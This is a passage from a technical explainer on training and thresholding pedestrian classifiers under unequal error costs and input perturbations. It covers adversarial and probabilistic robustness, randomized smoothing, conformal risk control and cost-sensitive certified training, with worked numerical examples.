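Under the 0–1 loss, an input adds to the adversarial risk if the classifier already gets it wrong, which the natural risk covers, or if the classifier gets it right but a change smaller than ε would carry it across the boundary. Inputs of the second kind lie in a strip along the boundary, and the perimeter is their share of all inputs, divided by ε. As the strip gets thinner, the perimeter approaches the length of the boundary, or its surface area in higher dimensions, with each stretch weighted by how many inputs lie there.

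The equation holds for every ε and for almost any way of measuring distance. It also holds for any weights on the two classes, so we can include the cost ratio by multiplying the pedestrian part by c. A pedestrian just inside the boundary then adds c times as much to the penalty as a clear patch just outside it. In the strip example, the clear inputs wrongly included in the region with half-width a + ε give it a natural cost of 2ε. The clear inputs just beyond its edges add another 2ε through the perimeter, for the total of 4ε found earlier.

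The penalty explains why robust training removes thin tendrils and small islands from a decision region, since these have a lot of boundary relative to the number of inputs they contain. Any boundary more than ε from every input adds nothing to the penalty, so the smoothing happens near the data, and the objective does not determine what the classifier does elsewhere.

The effect of boundary length can be seen in a plane where pedestrians fill a disc of radius r > 2ε and clear inputs are spread evenly around it. Let the classifier's pedestrian region be a concentric disc of radius b, with b between r − ε and r + ε. At c = 1, the inputs that count as errors fill a ring from b − ε to b + ε. The ring's area is 4πbε, which is 2ε times the circumference of the region. This area is smallest at b = r − ε, so the region shrinks by ε. On the line, equal costs left the boundary undecided within this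 range because the number of end points is the same wherever they lie. A curved boundary gets shorter as it moves inward, which breaks the tie in favour of "clear".

At c = 10, growing the disc to r + ε gives a loss of 4πε(r + ε), while shrinking it to r − ε gives a loss of 40πε(r − ε). Growing gives the lower loss for every disc with r above 2ε. The smoothing again tends to remove pedestrians from the region, and the cost ratio has to outweigh this.

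The theorem assumes two classes, the 0–1 loss and a classifier that can use any decision region. A neural network trains on a smoother loss and can represent only some regions, so the theorem describes the objective that adversarial training approximates but does not guarantee the boundary a particular training run will produce.

### How the boundary moves as ε grows

One can also start from the natural boundary and follow it as ε increases from zero. García Trillos and Murray derive an equation for its speed. Write D = c × g₁ + g₀ for the total weighted density and E = c × g₁ − g₀ for the difference, which is zero on the natural boundary. Let H be the sum of the boundary's curvatures, positive where the pedestrian region bulges outward. With slopes measured in the direction pointing into the pedestrian region, the boundary moves in that direction at speed

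v = ( D × H − slope of D ) / slope of E

for each unit of ε. The first term is a form of mean curvature flow, a process that mathematicians also use to describe surfaces that shrink their own area. Bulges in the pedestrian region move inward and dents fill up, so the boundary becomes straighter. The second term pushes the boundary towards places with fewer inputs. The denominator is small where the two classes blend into each other gradually, so the boundary moves furthest there.

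In the bell-curve example there is no curvature, so the caution comes only from the slope of D. At c = 10 each pedestrian counts ten times, so D rises towards the pedestrian side at the natural boundary. The boundary therefore moves into the clear side, initially by 0.29 per unit of ε. Extrapolating that rate to ε = 0.25 puts the boundary at −0.36, close to the exact −0.38.

García Trillos and Murray prove that in one dimension, under mild conditions on the densities, the moving boundary is the best possible one for small enough ε. In higher dimensions, they prove this only by assuming that the flow has smooth solutions. The theory does not cover the strip and disc examples, because their densities jump at the edges.

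Bungert, Laux and Stinson (*A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, 2024) removed the need to assume smooth solutions for each ε, though only for a modified training method. This method updates the classifier repeatedly, each time preparing for changes of size ε, and gives more weight to inputs far from the previous boundary. Without that weighting, a smooth starting boundary would not move at all when ε is small. Bungert and colleagues prove that as ε shrinks to zero, the sequence of boundaries approaches a mean curvature flow weighted by the density of the data, for as long as that flow stays smooth. They assume that the class densities vary smoothly and that the total density stays above some positive minimum throughout the region studied. A finite collection of photographs in 8,192 dimensions meets neither condition, so the result is best read as an explanation of why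 training tends towards short boundaries.

### Averaging only the bad perturbations

An average over all perturbations can hide a few very harmful ones, while a maximum may depend on a change that would almost never occur. Tail objectives average the loss over the worst share p of random perturbations. This average is known in finance as the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. It builds on the value at risk, which is the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most p. For a loss L,

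CVaR = min over α of [ α + E[ max(L − α, 0) ] / p ]

and the value at risk is a choice of α that reaches the minimum.

Classifier A from the earlier example had losses of 0.08, 0.16, 0.36, 0.51 and 1.20 on five equally probable versions of a patch. With p = 40%, the value at risk is 0.36, since two of the five losses exceed it. The CVaR is the average of those two, 0.86. With p = 100%, the CVaR is the average of all five losses, 0.46, and with p = 20% it is the worst loss, 1.20. Classifiers B and C have CVaRs of 0.53 and 0.39 at p = 40%, so C is the best of the three, as it is in the worst case.

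Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed training classifiers to withstand most perturbations instead of all of them. In their original objective, each input contributes its value at risk. Under the 0–1 loss, an input counts as an error only if the classifier gets more than a share p of its perturbed versions wrong. The value at risk is hard to minimise with gradients, so their training algorithm minimises the CVaR, which is an upper bound on it. For the 0–1 loss, the CVaR equals m/p, capped at 1, where m is the share of perturbed versions the classifier gets wrong. At p = 10%, an input with m = 3% contributes 0 under the original objective and 0.3 under CVaR.

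Multiplying the loss on pedestrians by c also multiplies their CVaR by c, so engineers can combine a tail objective with different weights for the two classes. In the bell-curve example with c = 10, suppose random changes are spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25. Under the original objective with p = 10%, an input is safe if it lies at least 0.20 from the boundary on the correct side. The boundary is then −0.29/0.80 = −0.36, between the natural −0.29 and the worst-case −0.38.

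At p = 50%, the original objective does not move this flat boundary. When an input is on the correct side, at most half of its symmetric perturbations fall on the wrong side, so the objective counts the same errors as the natural risk.

In high dimensions, the original objective has almost no effect even at much smaller values of p. Robey and colleagues study bell-shaped classes, flat boundaries and random changes spread evenly through a ball of radius ε. They show that, for any fixed p above zero, the gap between the best robust risk and the best natural risk shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. They present this as an advantage over adversarial training, whose gap does not shrink.

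The drawback of this result for a pedestrian classifier is that the objective preserves accuracy partly by requiring very little margin. The gap shrinks because a random change in a high-dimensional ball hardly ever points straight at the boundary. With 8,192 dimensions and p = 1%, an input counts as safe if it is at least about 0.026ε from a flat boundary. A wider margin would require larger perturbations or a much smaller p.

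### The spike and its repair

The original objective can also give zero loss to a classifier that mislabels a training point. *It Begins with a Boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2026) shows this with one red and one blue point in a plane and a sensible boundary between them. If a thin red spike is extended from the red region to the blue point, the classifier gets the blue point wrong, but the spike covers so little of the disc around the point that it affects less than a share p of the random perturbations. Both classifiers have zero loss, so minimizing the objective does not favor the sensible one.

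For pedestrians, this would mean a classifier that labels an original photograph of a person "clear" and nearly all noisy copies of it "pedestrian". The objective permits this because it depends only on the perturbed versions, and the original is a single point among infinitely many. Under CVaR, a spike adds to the loss in proportion to its volume, which removes most of the incentive to create one, although a wrong answer at one isolated point still adds nothing.

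The repaired objective uses, for each input, the larger of the plain loss on the original and the tail loss on its perturbed versions, so a wrong answer on the original always counts. Bungert and colleagues show that under the 0–1 loss this objective equals the natural risk plus a new kind of perimeter. The perimeter depends on the inputs that the classifier gets right but whose perturbed versions often cross the boundary. With a hard cut-off, it counts such an input only if more than a fraction p of its perturbed versions cross.

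The hard cut-off causes a second problem, which the repair does not solve. If a red and a blue point are so close that their perturbations overlap, a classifier can fill the overlap with fine red and blue stripes and still have zero loss for a suitable p. The stripes can be arbitrarily fine, so there are infinitely many such solutions. Bungert and colleagues replace the cut-off with CVaR and prove that a best region then exists for any data distribution.

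As p approaches zero, the lowest achievable risk approaches the lowest adversarial risk, with or without the repair, under mild conditions on the perturbations. The classifiers need not approach an adversarially trained one unless the perturbation distribution also gives weight to the actual data points near each input. If p is allowed to grow beyond 1, where p no longer represents a share, the ratio m/p can keep shrinking. The repaired objective then becomes the natural risk, while the original objective falls to zero for every classifier and no longer distinguishes between them.

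The repair made less difference in practice. Bungert and colleagues trained networks with both versions on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and randomly perturbed each misclassified image 100 times. Most of these images were still misclassified under all 100 perturbations. But both versions left some images that the network got wrong in the original and right under most perturbations, and the researchers found no strong evidence that the repair made such images rarer.

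They attribute the gap between theory and practice to estimating the CVaR from a limited sample of perturbations. They trained with 20 perturbations per image at each step, so at p = 1%, the worst 1% is a fifth of one perturbation.

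## Moving the threshold or retraining

Retraining a network takes labelled images, computing time and a new round of testing. Lowering an existing classifier's threshold changes a single number and also makes the classifier predict "pedestrian" more often. Engineers should therefore check whether a lower threshold would be enough before retraining.

### When a lower threshold is enough

Each threshold gives a classifier one miss rate and one false-alarm rate. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 traces out a trade-off curve between the two. At 1 the classifier misses every pedestrian, and at 0 it reports a pedestrian in every patch. Changing the threshold moves the classifier along this curve but does not change the curve itself.

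In the bell-curve example from the previous section, where pedestrians average +1 and clear inputs −1, all the training objectives pick points on the same curve. Ordinary training with equal costs would ideally give an input x a score of 1/(1 + e^(−8x)). This score rises steadily with x, so each boundary corresponds to exactly one threshold:

| Training objective, c = 10 | Boundary | Threshold that gives the same boundary on an ordinary network |
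|---|---|---|
| Natural | −0.29 | 9.1% |
| Worst case, ε = 0.25 | −0.38 | 4.4% |
| Worst case, pedestrians only | −0.45 | 2.6% |
| Gaussian noise, s = 0.5 | −0.58 | 0.99% |

An engineer can match the misses and false alarms of any robust objective without retraining the ordinary network, by setting its threshold to the value in the last column. Noise training at c = 10 corresponds to a threshold of 0.99%, which the 1/(1 + c) rule gives for c = 100. The noise doubles the variance and so moves the boundary twice as far, which has the same effect as raising c to 100 because 2 × ln 10 = ln 100.

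The match is exact only because the two bell curves have the same width. If one were wider, the pedestrian region could have two edges, and training with noise would move them by different amounts. No single threshold on the ordinary score would then reproduce the region learned with noise.

A threshold also cannot separate patches with the same score. In the example with a strip of pedestrians on a line, the ordinary classifier gives every clear input a score of 0, so no threshold can reproduce the margin that noise training adds at c = 10.

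### Two kinds of evidence

Real classifiers combine many kinds of evidence, and noise damages some kinds more than others. Suppose a classifier measures two independent features of each patch, body shape and fine texture. Body shape has a mean of +1 for pedestrians and −1 for clear patches, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Fine texture has means of +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The two classes are equally frequent and c = 1.

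On clean inputs the features are equally informative, because each mean lies two standard deviations from the midpoint. A classifier that used only one of them would be wrong 2.3% of the time. To combine them, the best rule multiplies each feature by 2 × mean / variance and adds the results:

natural rule: 8 × shape + 80 × texture

The classifier answers "pedestrian" if the total is above zero. The weights are in the ratio 1 to 10, which makes up for the smaller scale of the texture values. Using both features cuts the error rate to 0.23%.

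Now add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both features. The variance of body shape doubles, from 0.25 to 0.5. The variance of texture rises from 0.0025 to 0.2525, about a hundredfold, and the noise nearly drowns the texture signal. Training on noisy inputs gives

noise-trained rule: 4 × shape + 0.79 × texture

The weights are now about 5 to 1 in favour of shape. The two rules have these error rates:

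| Rule | Errors on clean inputs | Errors on noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.23% | 34.7% |
| Noise-trained | 2.1% | 7.7% |

The natural rule does badly in noise because it multiplies the noise in the texture by ten. Dividing its weights by 8 gives the score shape + 10 × texture, which averages +2 for pedestrians and −2 for clear patches. Noise doesn't change these averages, but it raises the standard deviation from 0.7 to 5.1, so the two classes overlap heavily.

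Lowering the threshold does little to fix this. An engineer would have to lower the natural rule's threshold from 0 to −5.2 to reduce its misses in noise to 7.7%. The rule would then report a pedestrian in 74% of clear patches, compared with 7.7% for the noise-trained rule.

The difference is even clearer when the costs are unequal. With c = 10 and each rule at its best threshold for noisy inputs, the natural rule has a total cost of 499 per 1,000 inputs, only just below the 500 for answering "pedestrian" every time. The noise-trained rule has a total cost of 197.

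Retraining changes which evidence the classifier relies on, which moving the threshold cannot do. The noise-trained rule has a higher error rate on clean inputs because it makes little use of a texture signal that is reliable there. When both kinds of error are weighted equally, it makes fewer errors overall if more than about 6% of inputs are noisy.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing is a way to use noise without changing the network's weights. It makes many noisy copies of a patch, has the network classify each one, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee for this vote. Suppose the network gives the winning answer on a share p of all possible noisy copies, and the noise has standard deviation s. With two classes, the winning answer stays the same under any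 change to the patch smaller than

R = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With s = 0.5, a 90% majority guarantees that the answer stays the same within a radius of 0.64, and a 99% majority within 1.16.

The proof uses the worst case, the network whose vote is easiest to overturn. Changing the patch shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. This lowers the winning share most if the network's decision boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift. A shift of size d then reduces the winning share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/s), which stays above one half as long as d is smaller than R.

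Voting does not repair a classifier that relies on the wrong evidence. Cohen and colleagues show that if a two-class network has a flat boundary, voting leaves all its answers unchanged. Both rules in the two-feature example have flat boundaries, so the natural rule would still be wrong on 34.7% of noisy inputs. Accepting "pedestrian" with less than half the votes would shift the rule's boundary without rotating it, as lowering the threshold does.

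A majority vote can even add misses. For the strip of pedestrians with a half-width of 0.5s, most noisy copies of any input land outside the strip, so the majority answer is "clear" everywhere. Answering "pedestrian" when it gets at least 9.1% of the votes would give the same region as noise training at c = 10, but voting requires running the network many times on every patch.

Wang and colleagues tried randomized smoothing on their own classifiers. It made the classifiers more robust to worst-case changes, but it did not improve the statistically robust risk or the error rate under random noise, and usually made both slightly worse. They explain that smoothing makes neighbouring inputs more likely to get the same answer, but that answer may be wrong. With unlimited noise, the smoothed classifier would give every input the same answer.

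The guarantee also covers only small changes. Cohen and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. With s = 0.25, their smoothed network classified 67% of the photographs correctly and guaranteed the correct answer for 49% against all changes smaller than 0.5. For changes up to 2, the highest share with a guaranteed correct answer was 19%. On their scale, a change of size 1 could turn a single pixel from black to white or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255. The noise itself changes a patch of 8,192 pixels by about 90s, but the guaranteed radius cannot go much beyond 4s, even with 100,000 noisy copies.

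Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Classifying one without a guarantee took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but a camera that takes 10 frames a second leaves only 0.1 seconds for a whole frame, which may contain many patches. With 100 copies, the vote was also too close to decide on 12% of photographs. A pedestrian classifier could treat such cases as pedestrians.

Randomized smoothing usually requires retraining anyway. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images, because a network trained without heavy noise often misclassifies the noisy copies that smoothing uses. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) confirms that standard smoothing still depends on such training for useful guarantees, and proposes a method that does not. The method replaces most of the noisy runs with a calculation that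 treats the network as roughly linear near each image, and it ran up to 494 times faster on small devices. The guarantee is still that the answer will not change, whether or not it is correct.

### Setting the threshold from held-out data

Conformal risk control also leaves the network unchanged. It finds how low the threshold must be to keep the expected miss rate under a chosen limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Conformal Risk Control* for any loss that never rises as the classifier becomes more cautious. The miss rate is such a loss, because lowering the threshold never creates a miss.

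The engineer sets a limit α and collects n labelled images that played no part in training. For each threshold t, let L₁(t) be the share of pedestrians that the classifier misses in the first image, L₂(t) the share in the second, and so on. The procedure picks the highest threshold for which

( L₁(t) + L₂(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + 1 ) / ( n + 1 ) ≤ α

The expected share of missed pedestrians in the next image is then at most α. The extra 1 in the formula is the loss on that image if the classifier misses everyone in it. If the next image comes from the same source as the others, each of the n + 1 images is equally likely to be the new one. Its expected loss is therefore no more than the average loss over all of them, which the formula keeps at or below α even in the worst case.

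For single patches, the procedure only requires sorting the scores of held-out pedestrian patches. With 999 patches and a limit of 1%, the formula allows nine misses, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. With 99 patches it allows none, and with fewer than 99 it cannot support a 1% limit.

The guarantee is an average over all the held-out collections the engineer might have drawn. With 999 patches, the chosen threshold has about a 46% chance of having a true miss rate above 1%. Angelopoulos and colleagues saw similar variation when they used 1,000 images to limit the share of gut polyp pixels missed to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

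An engineer who wants more certainty about one particular threshold can use the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm, which *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes as an alternative. It also sorts the held-out scores of one class, but picks a threshold that keeps that class's error rate below the limit with high probability. For 95% confidence in the example above, the threshold would be the fifth-lowest score instead of the tenth.

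Neither method limits false alarms. Applying conformal risk control to the natural rule in the two-feature example, with noisy held-out patches and a limit of 7.7%, would give the threshold that raises false alarms on 74% of clear patches.

The guarantee also fails if the new images come from a different distribution than the held-out ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the limit on the miss rate then rises by at most the sum of the distances between each held-out image's distribution and the new image's. Each distance is between 0 and 1. With 1,000 held-out images and a distance of 0.001 for each, the sum is 1, so the limit no longer rules out any miss rate.

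### Results with object detectors

Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, extended the method to detectors, which also have to place and label their boxes. They used 2,500 photographs of everyday scenes to set the thresholds and 2,500 more to test them. With DETR, a transformer-based detector, and a loss limit of 2%, the measured loss was 1.8%, and the detector kept an average of 18.9 boxes per photograph.

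That loss only compares the number of boxes with the number of objects. If a photograph shows three people and the detector keeps three boxes, the loss is zero wherever the boxes are. The 1.8% therefore does not measure how often the detector fails to locate a pedestrian. A later step in the method enlarges the boxes to cover the objects, under a separate limit.

In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) used a stricter loss on road scenes, under which an object counts as found only if a box of the right general type overlaps it enough. They left the weights of an existing detector, YOLOv8x, unchanged and set a limit of 20% on missed vehicles, two-wheelers and people. Their bad-weather photographs came from DAWN, a collection of traffic scenes in fog, rain, snow and sand.

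A single threshold for all the DAWN photographs missed 25.1% of objects in fog, exceeding the allowed miss rate there in 98% of 200 random splits. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather kept misses between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On BDD100K, a larger driving dataset, a threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds reduced misses to under 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

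A limit of 20% is already very lenient for a safety system, and lowering the threshold could not have reduced misses much further, because the detector produced no matching box for 11% to 18% of objects even at a minimum score of 0.001.

Taylor and colleagues also tried fixing the cost ratio instead of the miss rate. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather then barely changed the total cost, which was between 2% lower and 3% higher than with a single threshold. Separate thresholds are therefore mainly useful for keeping the miss rate within a limit in every kind of weather.

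They also trained a small second model to estimate the probability that each box is real, using the detector's score, the box's surroundings and some of the detector's internal measurements. The model keeps a box if this probability is at least 1/(1 + c). Such a model can reweight evidence the detector has already computed, which moving a threshold can't do, and it doesn't require retraining the detector. Its estimates also have to be accurate in the conditions where it is used. In fog, about 17% of boxes with estimates near the 9.1% cut-off for c = 10 were real, so the estimates were too low and the model discarded too many boxes.

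Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether thresholds still work in new conditions in a lidar detector for cars. They limited the share of wrong detections among those the system accepts, not the share of misses. When they treated every frame as independent, some thresholds let that share exceed the limit after a change from near to far objects or from clear weather to rain. Thresholds that stayed within the limit after these changes rejected most of the correct detections.

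In rain, the detector separated correct from wrong detections as well as before on a standard measure of the whole trade-off curve. A good curve therefore does not guarantee that an old threshold is still right. Patel and Jung also point out that frames from one drive are too similar to count as independent. When they counted whole recordings instead, neither of their two datasets was large enough to confirm any of the limits. Conformal risk control has the same problem, because 1,000 consecutive frames at 10 frames a second cover only 100 seconds of driving.

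### Choosing a route

To choose between moving the threshold and retraining, engineers can collect labelled images from the conditions in which the classifier will work and plot its trade-off curve for each condition.

| What the images show | What to do |
|---|---|
| Some threshold gives acceptable rates of both misses and false alarms | Move the threshold |
| The miss rate must stay under a stated limit, and the false alarms at that limit are acceptable | Set the threshold by conformal risk control, separately for each condition if necessary |
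| Every threshold with few enough misses gives too many false alarms | Retrain on perturbations like those in the images that cause the errors |
| Some pedestrians get no box at any threshold | Retrain or replace the detector |
| Small, deliberate changes to an image flip the answer | Use adversarial training, or randomized smoothing with a noise-trained network |

A retrained network needs a new threshold because its scores have changed. Suppose an engineer trains the two-feature classifier on noisy inputs and sets its threshold for them at c = 10, but the inputs on the road are clean. The total cost is then 97 per 1,000 inputs. Setting the threshold again on clean inputs lowers the total to 58. The natural rule would have a total of 7, which the noise-trained rule cannot match at any threshold.

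## Training with weighted errors and perturbed inputs

Retraining with unequal costs and random perturbations takes only two changes to an ordinary training program. The program alters each patch before the network scores it, and it multiplies the loss on pedestrians by the cost ratio c. The full procedure is:

1. Choose the perturbation distribution and the cost ratio, and hold back some labelled patches for checking.
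2. Take a batch of training patches and draw one perturbed copy of each, keeping its label.
3. Score the copies and compute the weighted cross-entropy loss for each.
4. Average these losses over the batch and update the parameters as in ordinary training.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network has seen every patch, then start another pass with new perturbations.
6. After each pass, compute the same weighted loss on perturbed copies of the held-out patches. Stop when it no longer falls, and keep the parameters that gave the lowest value.

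### Why one copy is usually enough

The statistically robust risk averages over every possible perturbation of a patch, so a single copy gives a very rough estimate for that patch. The errors are random, though, and they average out over a large collection. If the loss typically varies by σ between copies of the same patch, then N patches with C copies each give an average loss with a random error of about

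σ / √(N × C)

With σ = 1, one copy each of 100,000 patches gives an error of 0.003. With one copy each of 100 patches, the error is 0.1, and reducing it to 0.003 would take 1,000 copies of each patch.

Wang and colleagues add that a few badly handled inputs usually account for most of the total loss, so poor estimates for the others hardly matter. They got about the same results with five copies per input as with one, and training with one copy takes no longer than ordinary training. Even with one copy, the network trains on many versions of each input, because the noise is new on every pass.

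Small test sets need more copies. For a test set of 100 images, Wang and colleagues tried concentrating the copies on images for which the classifier's answers varied most between copies. This gave a somewhat steadier estimate for the same amount of computing, but made no noticeable difference on larger sets.

A large cost ratio makes a collection behave like a smaller one. A common measure of its effective size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 1,000 of 100,000 patches show pedestrians and c = 100, the effective size is about 3,900. Drawing ten noisy copies of each pedestrian and giving each copy a weight of 10 would reduce the error from the noise, but not the error from having only 1,000 pedestrians.

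Tail objectives also require several copies of each patch. With only one copy, the worst 10% of the losses is that single loss, so the CVaR equals the plain average.

### Choosing the perturbations

Wang and colleagues think it is usually impossible to model exactly the perturbations a network will encounter. They recommend training with a distribution that covers every change of concern, even if its shape differs from that of the real noise. In one of their tests on handwritten digits, a network trained on Cauchy noise also did reasonably well on uniform noise.

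Many of the changes that affect a car's camera are not independent noise in every pixel. Engineers can simulate five common ones like this:

| Condition | Change to the patch |
|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Add a random number to each pixel, with more variation in brighter pixels |
| Blur | Replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours |
| Fog | Blend each pixel with the brightness of the fog, more strongly for distant objects |
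| Darkness | Multiply every pixel by a number below 1, then add sensor noise |
| Partial occlusion | Paste part of another object over the patch |

Plain pixel noise is a poor substitute for fog or darkness because it hardly changes the overall brightness of a patch. On a scale from 0 to 1 with s = 0.1, the random changes nearly cancel over 8,192 pixels, and the average brightness moves by only about 0.001. Dusk can easily lower it by 0.05, about 45 times as much, and training on pixel noise does not expose the network to a change that large.

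In the standard model of fog, an object at distance d keeps a share e^(−βd) of its contrast, where β depends on how thick the fog is. When visibility is 100 m, β is about 0.03 per metre, so a pedestrian 20 m away keeps 55% of their contrast and one 50 m away keeps 22%. Simulating fog realistically therefore requires the distance to each object.

Simulating darkness requires adding noise because light arrives as separate photons, and the number that arrive varies randomly by about its square root. With a tenth of the light, the image is 3.2 times weaker relative to this variation, so patches that are only darkened would have too little noise.

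Simulated occlusions have to appear in patches without pedestrians as well as patches with them, or the network may learn that a pasted object indicates a pedestrian. If the object hides the person completely, the label "pedestrian" no longer fits what the patch shows.

Training noise should usually be stronger than the noise expected in use, because a guess that is too low does more harm than one that is too high. Wang and colleagues trained networks on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and measured how often they were right under random noise. The noise changed each pixel by up to about 8 or about 25 brightness levels out of 255:

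| Noise in training | Correct with noise up to 8 levels | Correct with noise up to 25 levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 57.6% |
| Up to 8 levels | 92.4% | 76.0% |
| Up to 25 levels | 88.1% | 89.9% |

Compared with guessing the size of the perturbations correctly, a team loses 13.9 percentage points if it trains for 8 levels and meets 25, but 4.3 if it trains for 25 and meets 8.

For pedestrian detection, distant people limit how strong the noise can be. Suppose a person's head is 0.1 brighter than the background, and s = 0.3. A head is about an eighth of a person's height, so for someone 96 pixels tall it covers roughly 12 by 12 pixels. Averaging over these 144 pixels reduces the noise to 0.025, and the head stands out by four standard deviations. For someone 32 pixels tall, the head covers only about 4 by 4 pixels, so averaging reduces the noise to 0.075 and the head stands out by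 1.3 standard deviations. The whole figure is easier to make out than its head, but the details that distinguish a person from a post are gone. In the Los Angeles recordings described earlier, most pedestrians were between 30 and 80 pixels tall.

The noisy copy is still labelled "pedestrian" even if nothing in it looks like one. As with the narrow strip, the network then classifies such patches as "clear" if both errors are weighted equally, and reports pedestrians in many empty patches if c is high. One way to limit this problem is to draw each copy's noise strength at random between zero and a maximum that is lower for small figures.

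The program should also add sensor noise before it enlarges a small patch to the classifier's input size. If it enlarges the 32-pixel person to 96 pixels first, the noise falls independently on 144 pixels of the head instead of 16, and the head stands out three times as clearly as it would in a real noisy picture.

### The weighted-digit experiment

Wang and colleagues tested unequal error weights together with noise on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. They gave the digit 8 a weight of 100 and every other digit a weight of 1. Their small network took 784 pixel values as input and had one layer of 256 units and ten outputs. They trained one version on clean digits and another on digits with Gaussian noise of s = 0.3, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Both versions trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training set.

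The naturally trained network quickly overfitted, fitting its training digits much better than new ones. Its weighted loss on noisy digits was several orders of magnitude higher than the noise-trained network's, for both training and test digits. The noise-trained network's final loss on noisy test digits was even lower than the naturally trained network's final loss on clean test digits.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gain on clean digits to fewer confident wrong answers, which this loss penalizes very heavily. If the network gives an 8 a score of 0.000001, the loss is 1,382, compared with 230 for a score of 0.1.

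A lower loss does not have to mean fewer misses. In the same example, the network could answer with another digit at either score. Wang and colleagues published only loss curves, with no miss rate or false-alarm rate for the digit 8. The false-alarm rate could be high, since training with a weight of 100 favors the answer "8" even for a digit that has a 2% chance of being an 8 and a 98% chance of being a 3.

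Comparing final losses also favours the noise-trained network, because natural training had overfitted by the end. Stopping it earlier, as in step 6, would have narrowed the gap on clean digits. The experiment is good evidence that noise stabilises training when errors are weighted very unequally, but it does not show how many 8s the noise kept from being misclassified.

### Protecting one class against worst-case changes

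Adversarial training searches for harmful changes to the input and can miss the worst one. Certified training uses a bound that covers every change within ε. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) adapts a certified method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter to weight some errors more heavily than others.

The method considers all permitted alterations of an image together. The set of outputs they can produce is too irregular to compute, so the method encloses it in a larger, simpler set. It uses this larger set to calculate J, a lower bound on the right answer's score minus the score of a particular wrong answer. If J is positive, no permitted alteration can make that wrong answer score higher than the right one.

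Zhang and Evans put the cost of each possible change of answer in a table called a cost matrix. For a pedestrian classifier, changing "pedestrian" to "clear" could cost c and the reverse could cost nothing. Training would then minimise

ordinary loss on clean patches + α × average over pedestrians of ln( 1 + c × e^(−J) )

The second term is large when a permitted change to a patch showing a pedestrian might make the classifier label it "clear". α sets how much this term matters relative to accuracy on unperturbed patches, where false alarms still count.

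On MNIST, Zhang and Evans allowed changes of up to 0.2 to every pixel. A network trained to protect all digits equally had no guarantee for 22.28% of the 8s, or 217 out of 974. Training a network to protect only the 8s reduced this to 5.75%, or 56. The error rate on all clean digits barely changed, going from 3.39% to 3.37%. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255, the share of trucks without a guarantee fell from 35.6% to 15.4%.

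The gains were generally largest when the cost matrix covered few changes. The share of 4s without a guarantee against being turned into 9s fell by nine tenths, from 10.08% to 1.02%. For all odd digits together, the share without a guarantee fell by less than a third. A two-class pedestrian classifier is a favourable case because only one change of answer is dangerous. The calculation becomes very slow for large networks, and Zhang and Evans describe their method as limited to toy models.

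Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the idea to larger networks. Randomized smoothing, described in the previous section, lets the network vote on many noisy copies of an image. Xin and colleagues calculate how large a change must be before a costly wrong answer can win the vote:

R = (s / 2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

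Here p₁ is the winning answer's share of the votes and p₂ is the largest share among the costly wrong answers. Suppose s = 0.5 and 60% of a patch's votes are for "pedestrian", 35% for "cyclist" and 5% for "clear". If every error is costly, p₂ is 35% and R is 0.16. If only "clear" is costly, p₂ is 5% and R rises to 0.47. The answer might still change to "cyclist" within that radius, but not to "clear".

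When a pedestrian classifier has only two classes, "clear" is the only possible wrong answer for an image of a pedestrian, so this formula gives the same radius as the standard one. Any improvement has to come from training. Xin and colleagues train on noisy images and penalize correctly classified images whose radius is below a target, with a heavier penalty where errors would be more serious.

For one vulnerable class of CIFAR-10, their method guaranteed safety against changes of size 0.5 on 54.8% of images, compared with 27.3% for the best method that weighted all errors equally. A simpler method, the combination of noise and weights in the six steps above, achieved most of this improvement. Ordinary training on Gaussian noise gave 22.3%, and increasing the weight of the protected class raised that to 50.6%, while overall accuracy fell only from 65.4% to 64.2%.

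The results on medical images were weaker. Xin and colleagues trained networks to recognise malignant skin lesions, with a miss costing ten times as much as a false alarm. Most of the lesions were benign, which pushed the networks towards answering "benign":

| Training method | Malignant lesions missed |
|---|---|
| Plain classifier, no smoothing | 60.7% |
| Gaussian noise with smoothing | 85.0% |
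| Gaussian noise with smoothing, extra weight on malignant lesions | 80.0% |
| Method of Xin and colleagues | 58.7% |

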